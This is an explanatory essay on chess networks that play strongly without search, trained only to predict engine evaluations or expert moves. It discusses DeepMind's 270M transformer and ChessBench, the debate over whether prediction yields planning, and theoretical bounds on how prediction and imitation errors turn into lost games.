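# Strong play from models trained only to predict expert moves and evaluations

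## The claim that good prediction brings planning ability

Chess programs have traditionally chosen each move by searching through a great many possible continuations and comparing the positions at the end of them. In recent years researchers have built neural networks that play strong chess without this search and are trained only to predict. A network receives a chess position and learns to output the win probability that a strong program computed for it, the move that such a program chose, or the move that a person played. During a game, a few lines of code turn the prediction into a move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network from Google DeepMind that reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that were trained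 on the games of weak players and outplayed all of those players.

Chess is perhaps the best-known planning problem in artificial intelligence, so these results are relevant to an older dispute about whether a system trained only to predict can plan.

### The objection and the reply

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter pays prizes for record compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia. In the FAQ of the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, he argues that better compression provably means better prediction, and that predicting the environment well is key to acting well in it. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor of 1964, which would be both the best possible predictor and the best possible compressor, but which no computer can fully carry out.

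Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward for what a system does), disagrees with this claim about language models. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in human text. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he calls this "mimicking people" and says it is "not about figuring out what to do". He argues that next-token prediction is not a real goal because a correct prediction changes nothing in the world.

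Even advocates of compression such as Hutter make a milder version of the objection, since they treat prediction and a rule for choosing actions as separate ingredients. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) record the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general artificial intelligence, and they write that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Their theory has one ideal system, Solomonoff's predictor, for passive environments, which the system only watches, and another, AIXI, for environments that respond to the system's actions. The Hutter Prize FAQ likewise uses decision theory to get from a model of the world to good actions. In chess, the rule for choosing actions can be just a loop over the legal moves that picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

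The reply to Sutton starts from how much ability good prediction requires. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the thoughts and ideas of the people who wrote the text. He suggested that a network that predicts this well could extrapolate to what a person more capable than anyone in its data would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a predictor may need more intelligence than the source it predicts. For example, a writer can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a model has to factorise the product to predict the factors from it.

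Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that text prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but disputed his step from the difficulty of the task to the nature of the networks. We can infer little from the best possible score on a task about the score that a particular network, with its own size and design, will reach. In a later interview with Patel, Sutskever sounded more guarded, offering inadequate generalisation as part of a possible explanation for why models do better on tests than in real use.

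*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes an experiment in which ordinary training fails to teach a model to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that, by the chain rule of probability, a sufficiently good next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution over sequences, including plans. But ordinary training may never produce such a predictor. In their task, several paths lead out from the central node of a small maze, one of them ends at a goal, and the model must write out the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead to see which path reaches the goal. During training, however, the model receives the correct earlier steps as input when it predicts each later one, so it can get every later step right by reading off a single connection. It learns that shortcut and fails to learn the first step,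 even for the kind of maze it trained on. Training the model to predict several tokens at once removed the failure in some settings.

Chess networks that score a single position cannot take this shortcut, because their input never includes part of the answer. Networks that learn from whole game records do receive the player's earlier moves, which may reveal some of the player's plan. How much this matters in chess is an empirical question, as is the broader question of whether ordinary training can reduce prediction error enough to produce strong play.

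### Log loss as code length

The link between prediction and compression is exact. Suppose a model gives probability $p$ to the event that then happens. Its log loss on that event is $\log_2(1/p)$, which is 0 for a certainty, 1 for a probability of one half and 3 for one eighth. Arithmetic coding stores a sequence of events in a file whose length in bits is almost exactly the sum of these losses, because it gives likely events short codes and unlikely events long ones. If one model gives probability 1/4 to each of the 80 moves in a game, the record takes up 160 bits; a model that gives each of them 1/2 needs only 80. A model with lower log loss therefore produces a shorter code. Reading the file back also requires the model, so Hutter's contest adds the length of the program to the length of the file. This stops contestants from hiding the text inside the program, but it also shuts out the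 large networks of modern AI, as *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* points out. Chess researchers minimise only the loss on the data and don't count the size of the network, even when it has 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

### Planning competence and planning process

People on both sides of the dispute use "planning" to mean both an ability and an internal process. Here, planning competence means reliably choosing moves that are good because of their distant consequences, no matter how the player chooses them. A planning process is a computation that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one.

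In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) made much the same distinction between the mechanism of explicit look-ahead and its effect, foresight. They asked how to describe a network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly, which nearly describes the chess networks that learn from engines. They chose to judge by behaviour, and proposed that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to think. They tested a network on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no explicit model of the game and no search program, yet it solved 99% of the test levels in the standard set, and it solved more when given extra computation before the first move.

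Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, thought such behaviour did not show a planning process, since other mechanisms might produce it. To count as planning, they required that a network form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They then examined the internal activity of a Sokoban network of the same design. Using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, they could decode the direction in which the network would later push a box off each square. They watched it drop an attractive route that turned out to be blocked and form a longer one. When they altered the internal plan, the network's behaviour changed to match.

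Ratings, match results and puzzle scores are therefore evidence of how well a model plays, but evidence of how it chooses moves has to come from inside the network. That evidence is strongest when researchers change something inside the network and the move changes as they predicted. The Sokoban work shows that a network can develop an internal plan without a programmed search, but those networks learned from reward, so it is still an open question whether training on prediction also produces planning.

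A table that listed the best move for every chess position would play perfectly without any planning. Legg and Hutter discuss such a table as an objection to their definition of intelligence and answer that they do not care how a machine gets its results. Nobody could build the table for chess, where almost every new game soon reaches positions that no training set contains. But a network could work in many ways that fall between the table and a full search program, and many of them could earn the same rating. Ruoss and colleagues call what their network does "amortized planning". An engine does the lengthy calculation in advance to produce the training data, and the network then needs only a quick estimate for each move.

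### Chess terms, engines and ratings

A position is the arrangement of the pieces, together with whose turn it is and a few other facts, such as whether castling is still allowed. A legal move is any move the rules allow in a position, and an average position has roughly 30. An engine is a program that plays chess. Search means that a program outside the network examines possible future positions while choosing a move. A player is searchless if it relies on network predictions without following lines of play, even if it scores each legal move once.

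A policy is a rule or network that gives a probability to each move in a position. A state-value is the estimated chance of winning from a position, and an action-value is the estimated chance after a given move in it. Engines usually express their evaluations in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues convert these into win percentages with a formula from Lichess:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

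where $c$ is the evaluation in centipawns. An advantage of one pawn comes to about 59%, and an advantage of three pawns to about 75%.

Temperature, $\tau$, is a setting that sharpens or flattens a policy, usually by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. If a policy gives three moves 50%, 30% and 20%, $\tau = 1$ leaves them unchanged, $\tau = 0.5$ raises the most probable move to about 66%, and $\tau = 0.1$ raises it to more than 99%. Near zero, the player almost always makes its most probable move.

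Three engines recur in this literature. Stockfish is an open-source engine that combines a very fast search with a small neural network that evaluates positions. AlphaZero, from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and uses a network's policy and values to guide its search. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine that builds on AlphaZero's approach.

The Elo scale turns results between players into ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

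$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 400 points gives $1/(1+0.1)$, or about 91% of the points. Only the difference between ratings enters the formula, so a rating has meaning only relative to the players who produced it, and one cannot directly compare ratings from different pools. Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

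### What a chess model can learn to predict

**An engine's evaluations.** Here the engine, which researchers call the oracle, supplies a number for each training example. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish with a limit of 50 milliseconds per evaluation and trained networks on either kind of value. With action-values, the input is a position $s$ together with a move $a$, and the output is an estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ of the win probability. The player runs the network once for every legal move and takes the highest result:

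$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

With state-values, the network evaluates only positions. The player tries each legal move on an internal board and evaluates the resulting position. The opponent moves next, so the player picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value.

**Training on an engine's chosen move** is called behavioural cloning. The network learns only which move the engine chose. It outputs a probability for every possible move in a single pass, and the most probable one is played. The chosen move contains less information than a set of action-values, because it doesn't show whether the second-best move was just as good or would have lost the queen. Both this method and training on evaluations are forms of distillation, in which one system learns to reproduce the outputs of another, usually slower, system.

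Behavioural cloning can also train networks to predict human moves. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on written game records from Lichess, character by character, without giving them a board or the rules. To play, a network continues the record of the current game at a temperature the researchers set. The Maia networks, which Zhang and colleagues used to calibrate their ratings, learned from players within narrow rating bands. An accurate predictor of human moves also has to predict human mistakes, so one might expect it to play no better than the people it learned from.

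Sutton told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The same criticism applies to a network that predicts moves, because it learns what a player did in a given situation. It applies less to a network that predicts action-values, which are forecasts of how the game will turn out. But these forecasts come from Stockfish, and training never checks them against the result of an actual game. Stockfish also makes its forecasts by searching, which means much of the looking ahead happens before the network's training begins.

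## How prediction error turns into lost games

If a network gave the exact value of every legal move in every position, a player could play perfectly without looking ahead, because a move's value already accounts for everything that can follow it. Real networks are only approximately right. Theorists have derived limits on how much the errors can worsen play, both for networks that predict values and for networks that predict an expert's moves. These limits are often too loose to guarantee anything over a game as long as chess, but the derivations show which errors lose games.

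### Playing the highest-valued move

The true value of move $a$ in position $s$, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the player's chance of winning after making that move and then playing as well as possible, with a draw counted as half a win. The value of the position, $V^*(s)$, is the value of its best move, $a^*$. A player who has exact values and always picks the move with the highest one never lowers the value of the position, so no search could improve the result. This holds only if the description of the position is complete, which in chess means including the earlier positions of the game, because repeating a position for the third time can turn a win into a draw. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues receive almost none of this history.

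Now suppose that every estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, and that the player picks the move $\hat{a}$ with the highest estimate. Then

$$\begin{aligned} Q^*(s,\hat{a}) &\ge \hat{Q}(s,\hat{a}) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ \hat{Q}(s,a^*) - \varepsilon \\ &\ge Q^*(s,a^*) - 2\varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

The middle step holds because $\hat{a}$ has the highest estimate, and the other two hold because no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The chosen move is therefore worth at most $2\varepsilon$ less than the best move. If $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, for example, a move worth 60% and a move worth 58% may both appear to be worth 59%.

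The opponent's replies add nothing to the loss because the true values already account for them. Each of the player's own moves lowers the value by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the total loss over $T$ moves is at most $2\varepsilon T$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 point and $T$ is 40, this bound is 80 points, which guarantees nothing from a level position (worth 50%) and only 20% from a certain win. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 points, the bound is 8 points, which guarantees 42% from a level position.

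Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a version for tasks without a fixed end, in which each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The total loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and a $\gamma$ of 0.975 gives the same 80 points as a game of 40 moves. They were responding to a concern that small errors in a value function might lead to arbitrarily bad performance. Their proof covers chess against an opponent with fixed habits. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extends the analysis to tasks in which the player prepares for the worst outcome, as one would against a perfect opponent.

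Actual losses can be far smaller than the limit. An error that affects every move in a position equally doesn't change their ranking, and if the best move leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, the player will always choose it. A player would lose the full 80 points only if its errors combined in the worst possible way on all 40 moves.

Nobody can calculate $\varepsilon$ for a real chess network, because the calculation requires the true values. Singh and Yee describe a substitute that compares the estimate for each position with the best estimate one step later. If the largest disagreement is $\delta$, then $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.975, the true error could be up to 40 times the largest observed disagreement.

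### Average error and worst-case error

The guarantee requires a small error in every position the player might face. Training lowers the average loss over the positions in the data, but a network can reach a low average and still be badly wrong in a few of them. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as a tension between two fields. Control engineers often require a controller to be good for all possible inputs, while statisticians accept that this is impossible in complicated problems and aim for good average performance.

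Suppose two networks each have an average error of 1 point. The first is off by 1 point everywhere, so it misranks only moves that are nearly equal. The second is right in 99% of positions, but in the other 1% it rates a losing move as a certain win. If each of the 40 positions in a game independently has a 1% chance of being one of these, the second network will meet at least one in about a third of its games, and it will play the losing move there after playing perfectly up to that point.

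The average error also depends on which moves and positions go into it. Ruoss and colleagues train their action-value networks on all the legal moves in each position. Most legal moves are bad, so the win percentages in their data cluster near zero. A network can lower its average error a good deal by rating hopeless moves accurately, even though the player's choice depends on the few best moves. Because the player picks the move with the highest estimate, greatly underestimating one of 30 bad moves doesn't affect the choice, but greatly overestimating one leads the player to make that move.

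*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of training positions can matter. The study compared several methods of fine-tuning a Leela network to play better without search. The version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost roughly 260 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring about 18% against the original network. Puzzles usually have a single winning move, whereas a game also requires good choices in many quieter positions.

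### The cost of one missed move

Log loss, the usual error measure for move-predicting networks, can hide a decisive mistake in the same way. For example, two models might predict a strong player's 40 moves in a game and both give the same high probability to 39 of them. In the remaining position, only one move avoids defeat, and the better model gives it 90% while the weaker model gives it 10%.

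The log loss on that move is $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits, for the better model and $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or 3.32 bits, for the weaker one. The difference is 3.17 bits on that move, or 0.08 bits per move averaged over the game's 40 moves. The weaker model matches the strong player in 39 of 40 positions and still usually loses. If it samples from its probabilities, it plays the saving move one time in ten. A low temperature prevents many occasional sampling mistakes, but here it makes the saving move even less likely, because the model will almost always play another move that it rates above 10%.

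The same 3.17 bits might not have affected the game if they had been spread evenly over the 40 moves. They would lower a probability of 90% to about 85% on each move, and at a low temperature the model would still make the same moves. The two imperfect models would have the same log loss, but one would lose a game that the other saved.

Whether a network ranks the right move first can therefore matter more than how close it comes. Miłosz and colleagues found that the solution was the original Leela network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Their fine-tuning mostly fixed such near misses and recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

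Work on language models supports a similar conclusion about log loss. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies whether a model gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. It shows that when training data are limited, a low average log loss does not guarantee good results on a later task. It also describes a task where repeated sampling succeeded even though the model's log loss was high.

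Prediction error is still a useful guide to playing strength when the models being compared had similar training. When Ruoss and colleagues increased the size of the network and the dataset, performance on the test data, puzzle accuracy and general playing strength all improved. But loss alone doesn't determine a model's rating, and a further small reduction in loss may not fix the moves that decide games.

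### Compounding errors in imitation

Errors in behavioural cloning can also compound. Each move in a game helps determine the next position, whereas a model's predictions in ordinary supervised learning don't affect which examples it sees next. Once a cloned player makes a move that the expert would have avoided, it may reach positions that rarely occur in the expert's games. It has had little training on such positions, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

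Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Let $m$ be the probability that the model disagrees with the expert in a position from the expert's own games, and let each of $T$ steps carry a cost between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{model}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 m$$

Until the model first disagrees with the expert, the two have made the same moves, so the model is still in the expert's positions and its error rate there, $m$, applies. The chance that it disagrees at some point in a game of $T$ steps is therefore at most $Tm$. In the worst case, every step from the first disagreement onwards incurs the full penalty, up to $T$ in total. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of $T^2 m$.

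When $m$ is 1% and $T$ is 40, the bound allows 16 mistakes per game, compared with the 0.4 one might expect from multiplying $m$ by $T$. If a model matches the expert in 39 of 40 positions, $m$ is 2.5% and the bound allows a mistake on every move.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that quadratic growth does occur in some problems. It cites a formula for a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The formula applies to sequences built from two symbols, where one slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip corrects them. At an error rate of 1%, such a model gets 0.4 symbols wrong on average in 40 steps if it always receives the correct previous symbol. If it has to continue from its own output, the formula gives about 6.4.

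In chess, unlike in this setting, only the final result counts. A player can lose at most one game, however early the first mistake comes, so the same argument gives a limit of $Tm$ instead of $T^2 m$. An error rate of 1% over 40 moves could then lower the player's expected score by up to 40 percentage points.

Even this limit assumes the worst about every disagreement with the expert. Many positions have several good moves, and a model that chooses a different one from the expert may lose nothing. Ross and colleagues derived a tighter bound for cases in which the expert could recover from a mistake. If a single wrong move raises the expert's later cost by at most $u$, and the error rate $m$ is measured on positions the model reaches, the extra cost is at most $uTm$. In chess, a slightly passive move may add almost nothing to the later cost, while losing a queen can lose the game.

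The bound also does not account for generalisation, which may let a cloned player keep playing reasonably in positions outside the expert's games. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a cloned chess network that followed the rules and often chose sensible moves in positions very unlike its training data.

### From the expert's positions to the model's own

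How far the positions shift depends on where the training data came from. Ruoss and colleagues took their positions from games between people on Lichess, so the data include many positions that follow human mistakes. Such positions would be much rarer in Stockfish's own games. Training on action-values also helps because the network learns the values of bad moves that the expert would never have played.

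Leela's networks learn from games that Leela played with search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that the same network plays worse without search and reaches different positions, so they had it play against itself without search and learn from those games. A new opponent may also steer play toward different positions, even if the model plays exactly as the expert would. The bound doesn't account for this because it assumes that opponents behave as they did in the training games.

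Ross and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The current model plays, the expert labels the positions the model reaches, and a new model trains on the old and new data together. *An Invitation to Imitation* reports results from a driving game in which ordinary cloning failed three or four times per lap, and adding more of the expert's driving did not fix the problem. DAgger quickly brought failures close to zero with the same number of labelled examples. The method would suit chess well, since an engine can label any position and doing so requires only computing time.

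### When game length stops mattering

For over a decade the quadratic bound was the standard account of behavioural cloning. Foster and colleagues (2024) then showed that, under certain conditions, the dependence on length disappears. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result as follows. A model trains with log loss on $n$ complete games by the expert, and the network can represent $|\Pi|$ different policies, one of which is the expert's. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

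$$D_H^2(\text{model}, \text{expert}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the model's distribution over whole games differs from the expert's. Its square ranges from 0 to 2. If games are scored from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's. The formula does not include the length of the game.

The older bound assumes a fixed error rate per move, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of training games. Longer games give the model more chances to go wrong but also more moves to learn from, so its error rate per move can fall enough to offset the extra length. This works only under two conditions, both of which chess meets. One network must use the same parameters for every move, so that $|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with the length of the game, and the total reward for a long game must be no larger than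 for a short one.

The formula gives no useful bound for a large network. If a network has 270 million parameters stored in 16 bits each, and every possible setting of them counts as a policy, the right-hand side is about 600 for 10 million games. The quantity it bounds can't exceed 2. The theorem shows that long games need not be harder to imitate than short ones, but it can't prove that a particular chess network plays well.

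In chess, the most doubtful condition is that the network can represent the expert's policy. Stockfish may examine a huge number of positions before it moves, while a network performs a fixed amount of computation. Rohatgi and colleagues mention that the condition can fail when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. They prove that the dependence on length can then return. Even with more data, training with log loss may produce a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to $T$.

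*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a model that must use one adjustable number for two kinds of sequence. Most sequences are fair coin flips, and a setting of 0 gives the correct probabilities for these. One sequence in every $T$ consists entirely of ones, for which the best setting is 1. With a setting of 0, the model would be wrong only on the rare sequences, but its log loss on each of them adds up over all $T$ symbols and outweighs the small loss per symbol that a setting of 1 causes on the common ones. Training therefore sets the number to 1, which makes the model noticeably wrong about nearly every sequence. Log loss gives too much weight to a rare case here, whereas it gave too little to the decisive position in the game of 40 moves.

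Jiang and colleagues also found an efficient training method that limits the factor to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, or about 6 for 40 moves. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method that returns a model of the same kind can do better in general. Their proofs concern models with fixed features and only two symbols, which are much simpler than a chess transformer, so it is unclear how much of this amplification occurs in chess.

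### Errors in the labels

Networks that learn from an engine have another source of error, because the engine's evaluations are themselves estimates. If $Q^{SF}$ is Stockfish's value for a move, then

$$|\hat{Q} - Q^*| \le |\hat{Q} - Q^{SF}| + |Q^{SF} - Q^*|$$

The total error is at most the network's distance from Stockfish plus Stockfish's distance from the truth, and training aims to reduce only the first. If each reached half a point, $\varepsilon$ could be a full point, and the limit over 40 moves would again be 80 points. The two errors may partly cancel, so the network can be closer to the truth than Stockfish in some positions.

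Ruoss and colleagues produced their labels with a version of Stockfish that spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move. In their tournament, this version reached a rating of 2711, while Stockfish with 1.5 seconds for the whole position, about the same total time, reached 2935. By the Elo formula, the higher-rated version would score about 78% of the points in a match between them. Even a network that copied the labels perfectly would therefore fall well short of Stockfish's best play in that time.

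The true value of a chess position is also not obvious. If both sides play perfectly, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so the only possible values are 100%, 50% and 0%. Estimates that were always within 25 points of these would be enough for perfect play, since the smallest possible mistake lowers the value by 50 points. Stockfish's percentages can fall between these values, such as 59% for an advantage of one pawn, which is 9 points too high if the position is a draw and 41 points too low if it is a win. Such a number makes more sense as a forecast for players who make mistakes, and its accuracy then depends on who is playing.

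The labels lose information even when Stockfish has found a forced checkmate, because Ruoss and colleagues assign 100% to every such move, whether the mate takes three moves or many more. These values give no basis for choosing the quicker win, so a player that relies on them may switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. The team reports that its player sometimes drew or even lost from overwhelming positions, because small chances of a mistake add up as the game goes on.

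## DeepMind's chess transformer, trained to predict engine evaluations

Despite these flaws in its labels, DeepMind's network learned to play very well. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) first described it in February 2024. A revision released that October, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used a different loss function and had somewhat better results.

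### The ChessBench dataset

The team downloaded 10 million Lichess games from February 2023, mostly between people of widely varying strength. After removing duplicates, it had about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, with an average of about 29 moves per position. This produced ChessBench, a dataset of 15.3 billion position-move pairs, each with a score. Computing the scores on a single processor would have taken about 8,680 days, or nearly 24 years.

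The training uses only the positions from the games, not the moves people chose or the results. The team shuffles the positions, so the network never learns which position followed which. For testing, the team used another 1,000 games, from March 2023, which gave it about 1.8 million scored moves. The data (1.1 terabytes) and the networks' weights are free to download from the project's code repository, Google DeepMind's *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024).

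### From a Stockfish score to a label

The Lichess formula converts Stockfish's scores into win percentages, so a move that leaves the player 100 centipawns ahead gets 59.1%. Lichess based the formula on real games, with games between players rated 2300 as its benchmark. The conversion shrinks the differences between positions that are already won or lost. Going from a level position to a three-pawn advantage adds 25 percentage points, but going from six pawns ahead to nine adds only about 6.

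The network outputs a probability for each of 128 bins rather than a single percentage. The bins span 0% to 100%, and each is about 0.78 points wide. A value of 59.1% falls in the 76th bin, which runs from 58.6% to 59.4%. In the February version, that bin was the only correct answer, and the network was trained to minimise log loss on it. This loss penalises the network as heavily for choosing the neighbouring bin as for choosing one near 0%.

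The October version uses a smoothed loss called HL-Gauss, which spreads each label over nearby bins in the shape of a bell curve. *Stop Regressing*, a paper on training value functions by classification, includes code for the calculation. As *Stop Regressing* (2024) sets it out, the target probability for bin $i$, which runs from $b_i$ to $b_{i+1}$, is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_{i+1}-q}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_i-q}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

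where $q$ is the win probability from Stockfish, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the width of the bell curve and $Z$ makes the targets add up to one. Ruoss and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.75 divided by the number of bins, or three quarters of a bin. (They print the result as roughly 0.05, but with 128 bins it is about 0.006.) The label for 59.1% then puts 49% on its own bin, 29% on the bin above and 18% on the bin below, so a near miss costs much less than a wild guess.

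If the network gives bin $i$ the probability $p_i$, its loss on the example is $-\sum_i y_i \log p_i$. To turn its output back into a single value, the player takes the average of the bin centres $c_i$, weighted by the probabilities:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_i p_i\, c_i$$

The player uses only this average. If the network assigns nearly all its probability to a value of 50% for one move, and splits its probability equally between winning and losing for another, the player treats the two moves as equally good.

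These choices seem to matter less than one might expect. In the February version, small networks trained with between 16 and 256 bins solved between 83.0% and 84.4% of a set of puzzles. The team concluded that more bins improve performance, but the best result came from 64 bins. The team also trained a network to predict the percentage directly, as a single number. It solved slightly more puzzles than a network trained with the unsmoothed bins (82.6% against 81.3%), but agreed with Stockfish's choice of move less often (58.9% against 62.3%).

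### The network

The network receives a position as a string of 77 characters, with one token per character. The first 64 describe the squares of the board, and the other 13 record whose turn it is, which castling moves are still available, whether a pawn capture called en passant is possible, and the values of two move counters. One more token represents the move to be scored, from a list of 1,968 possible moves.

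This format doesn't encode the layout of a chessboard, so the network has to learn from the data that e4 is next to e5, or that a bishop on one corner attacks the opposite corner. The string always describes the board from White's side, so the network also has to learn how to play each colour.

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It represents each token as a list of numbers (1,024 in the largest version) and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention passes information between tokens, and a second operation then transforms each list separately. Language models usually block information from passing from later tokens to earlier ones. The DeepMind team removed that restriction, so information about any square can reach any other square within one layer.

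The largest network has 270 million parameters and 16 layers, so it does the same amount of calculation for every move it scores, however hard the position is. Training took 10 million steps of 4,096 examples each, about 2.7 passes through the data, on 128 of Google's specialised chips.

### Choosing a move

During a game, the player runs the network once for each legal move and makes the move with the highest average value. An ordinary program lists the legal moves, so the player can't make an illegal one.

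The team added a few exceptions to this rule. Always playing the top-rated move would lead to the same games repeatedly, so for the first five moves the network chooses at random, weighting each move by $e^{\hat{Q}/0.005}$. This makes a move about seven times as likely as one rated a percentage point lower.

The network has no record of which positions have already occurred, so the player also needs a separate check for repetition. If a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw, the program sets that move's value to 50%. This accounts for the final repetition, but the player still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

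The main exception is for positions that are already won. The top bin, which includes all forced checkmates, starts at 99.2%, or an advantage of about 13 pawns. To keep the player from switching back and forth between winning plans, the program checks whether the five best moves all have predicted values above 99%. If they do, and Stockfish's evaluations confirm it, the program plays the one that Stockfish ranks highest.

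In those positions the player is not strictly searchless. The exception helps it finish the game after it has reached a winning position, but doesn't help it get there. The team used the exception when playing on Lichess, so the player's ratings there include some help from Stockfish.

### Strength at three sizes

The team trained networks of three sizes on the full dataset and entered them in a tournament with other chess programs. It also tested them on 10,000 puzzles from Lichess.

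| Network | Layers | Numbers per token | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M | 8 | 256 | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136M | 8 | 1,024 | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270M | 16 | 1,024 | 2299 | 95.4% |

By the Elo formula, the largest network would score about 83% of the points against the smallest and 56% against the middle one. Most of the improvement came from the first increase in size, which multiplied the number of parameters by 15. The second increase doubled the number of parameters by doubling the number of layers. The absolute ratings are somewhat arbitrary, because the team set the scale by assigning the 270M network its Lichess rating against bots.

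The same network also played 174 blitz games, in which each side has only a few minutes, against humans on Lichess and reached a rating of 2895. Few people on the site have ratings that high, and the team describes this as grandmaster level. The rating is far above the network's 2299 against bots, and the gap has several possible causes, including differences between the two groups of players.

Some of its games are fairly direct evidence that it can plan. In one, against a person rated 2145, the network gave up two pawns to reach a position in which White's bishop could not stop a pawn from promoting. Its moves agreed with Lichess's Stockfish analysis. The loss of material was obvious immediately, but the benefit came only several moves later, so a player that only counted pieces would have declined the sacrifice.

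The network differs from Stockfish more often than its rating might suggest. In the February version, the 270M network chose Stockfish's top move in 69.4% of test positions, compared with 64.2% for the 9M network. The team also compared the network's ranking of all legal moves with Stockfish's, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The 270M network scored 0.300, which means that, ignoring ties, it put about 65% of pairs of moves in the same order as Stockfish, compared with 50% for guessing.

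Most of these differences probably don't weaken the model's play, since they concern hopeless moves or moves that are almost equally good. But neither measure shows how much the other differences weaken it.

The February version also included AlphaZero's networks without their usual search. The better of the two, which chose moves by the value of the resulting position, had a tournament rating of 1853 and solved 82.1% of the puzzles, fewer than DeepMind's 9M transformer. AlphaZero's network was larger, with about 28 million parameters, so size alone does not explain the difference. But the networks differed in training and purpose, so the comparison doesn't show which part of DeepMind's method was responsible.

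### Puzzles and whole solutions

In a Lichess puzzle, the player has to find the winning (or saving) line from a position that arose in a real game. The player makes a move, Lichess plays the opponent's reply, and this continues until the solution ends. Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every move matches the solution.

This rule is generally fair because, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* explains, every move in a Lichess solution is meant to be an "only move", meaning that any alternative would leave the player considerably worse off. Checkmates are an exception, since Lichess accepts any move that gives mate.

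Getting the first move right is weaker evidence, partly because a player may choose it for the wrong reason. For example, a player might find the correct queen sacrifice because it gives check, then miss the quiet move needed to make it win. According to Lichess' *Puzzle Themes*, about 85% of the site's puzzles require at least two correct moves, and about a third require three or more.

The two ways of scoring can give substantially different results. *Out-of-distribution Tests* describes a network of the same size trained only on Stockfish's best moves. On ordinary puzzles, its move matched Stockfish's 70.5% of the time, but it completed only 58.8% of the solutions.

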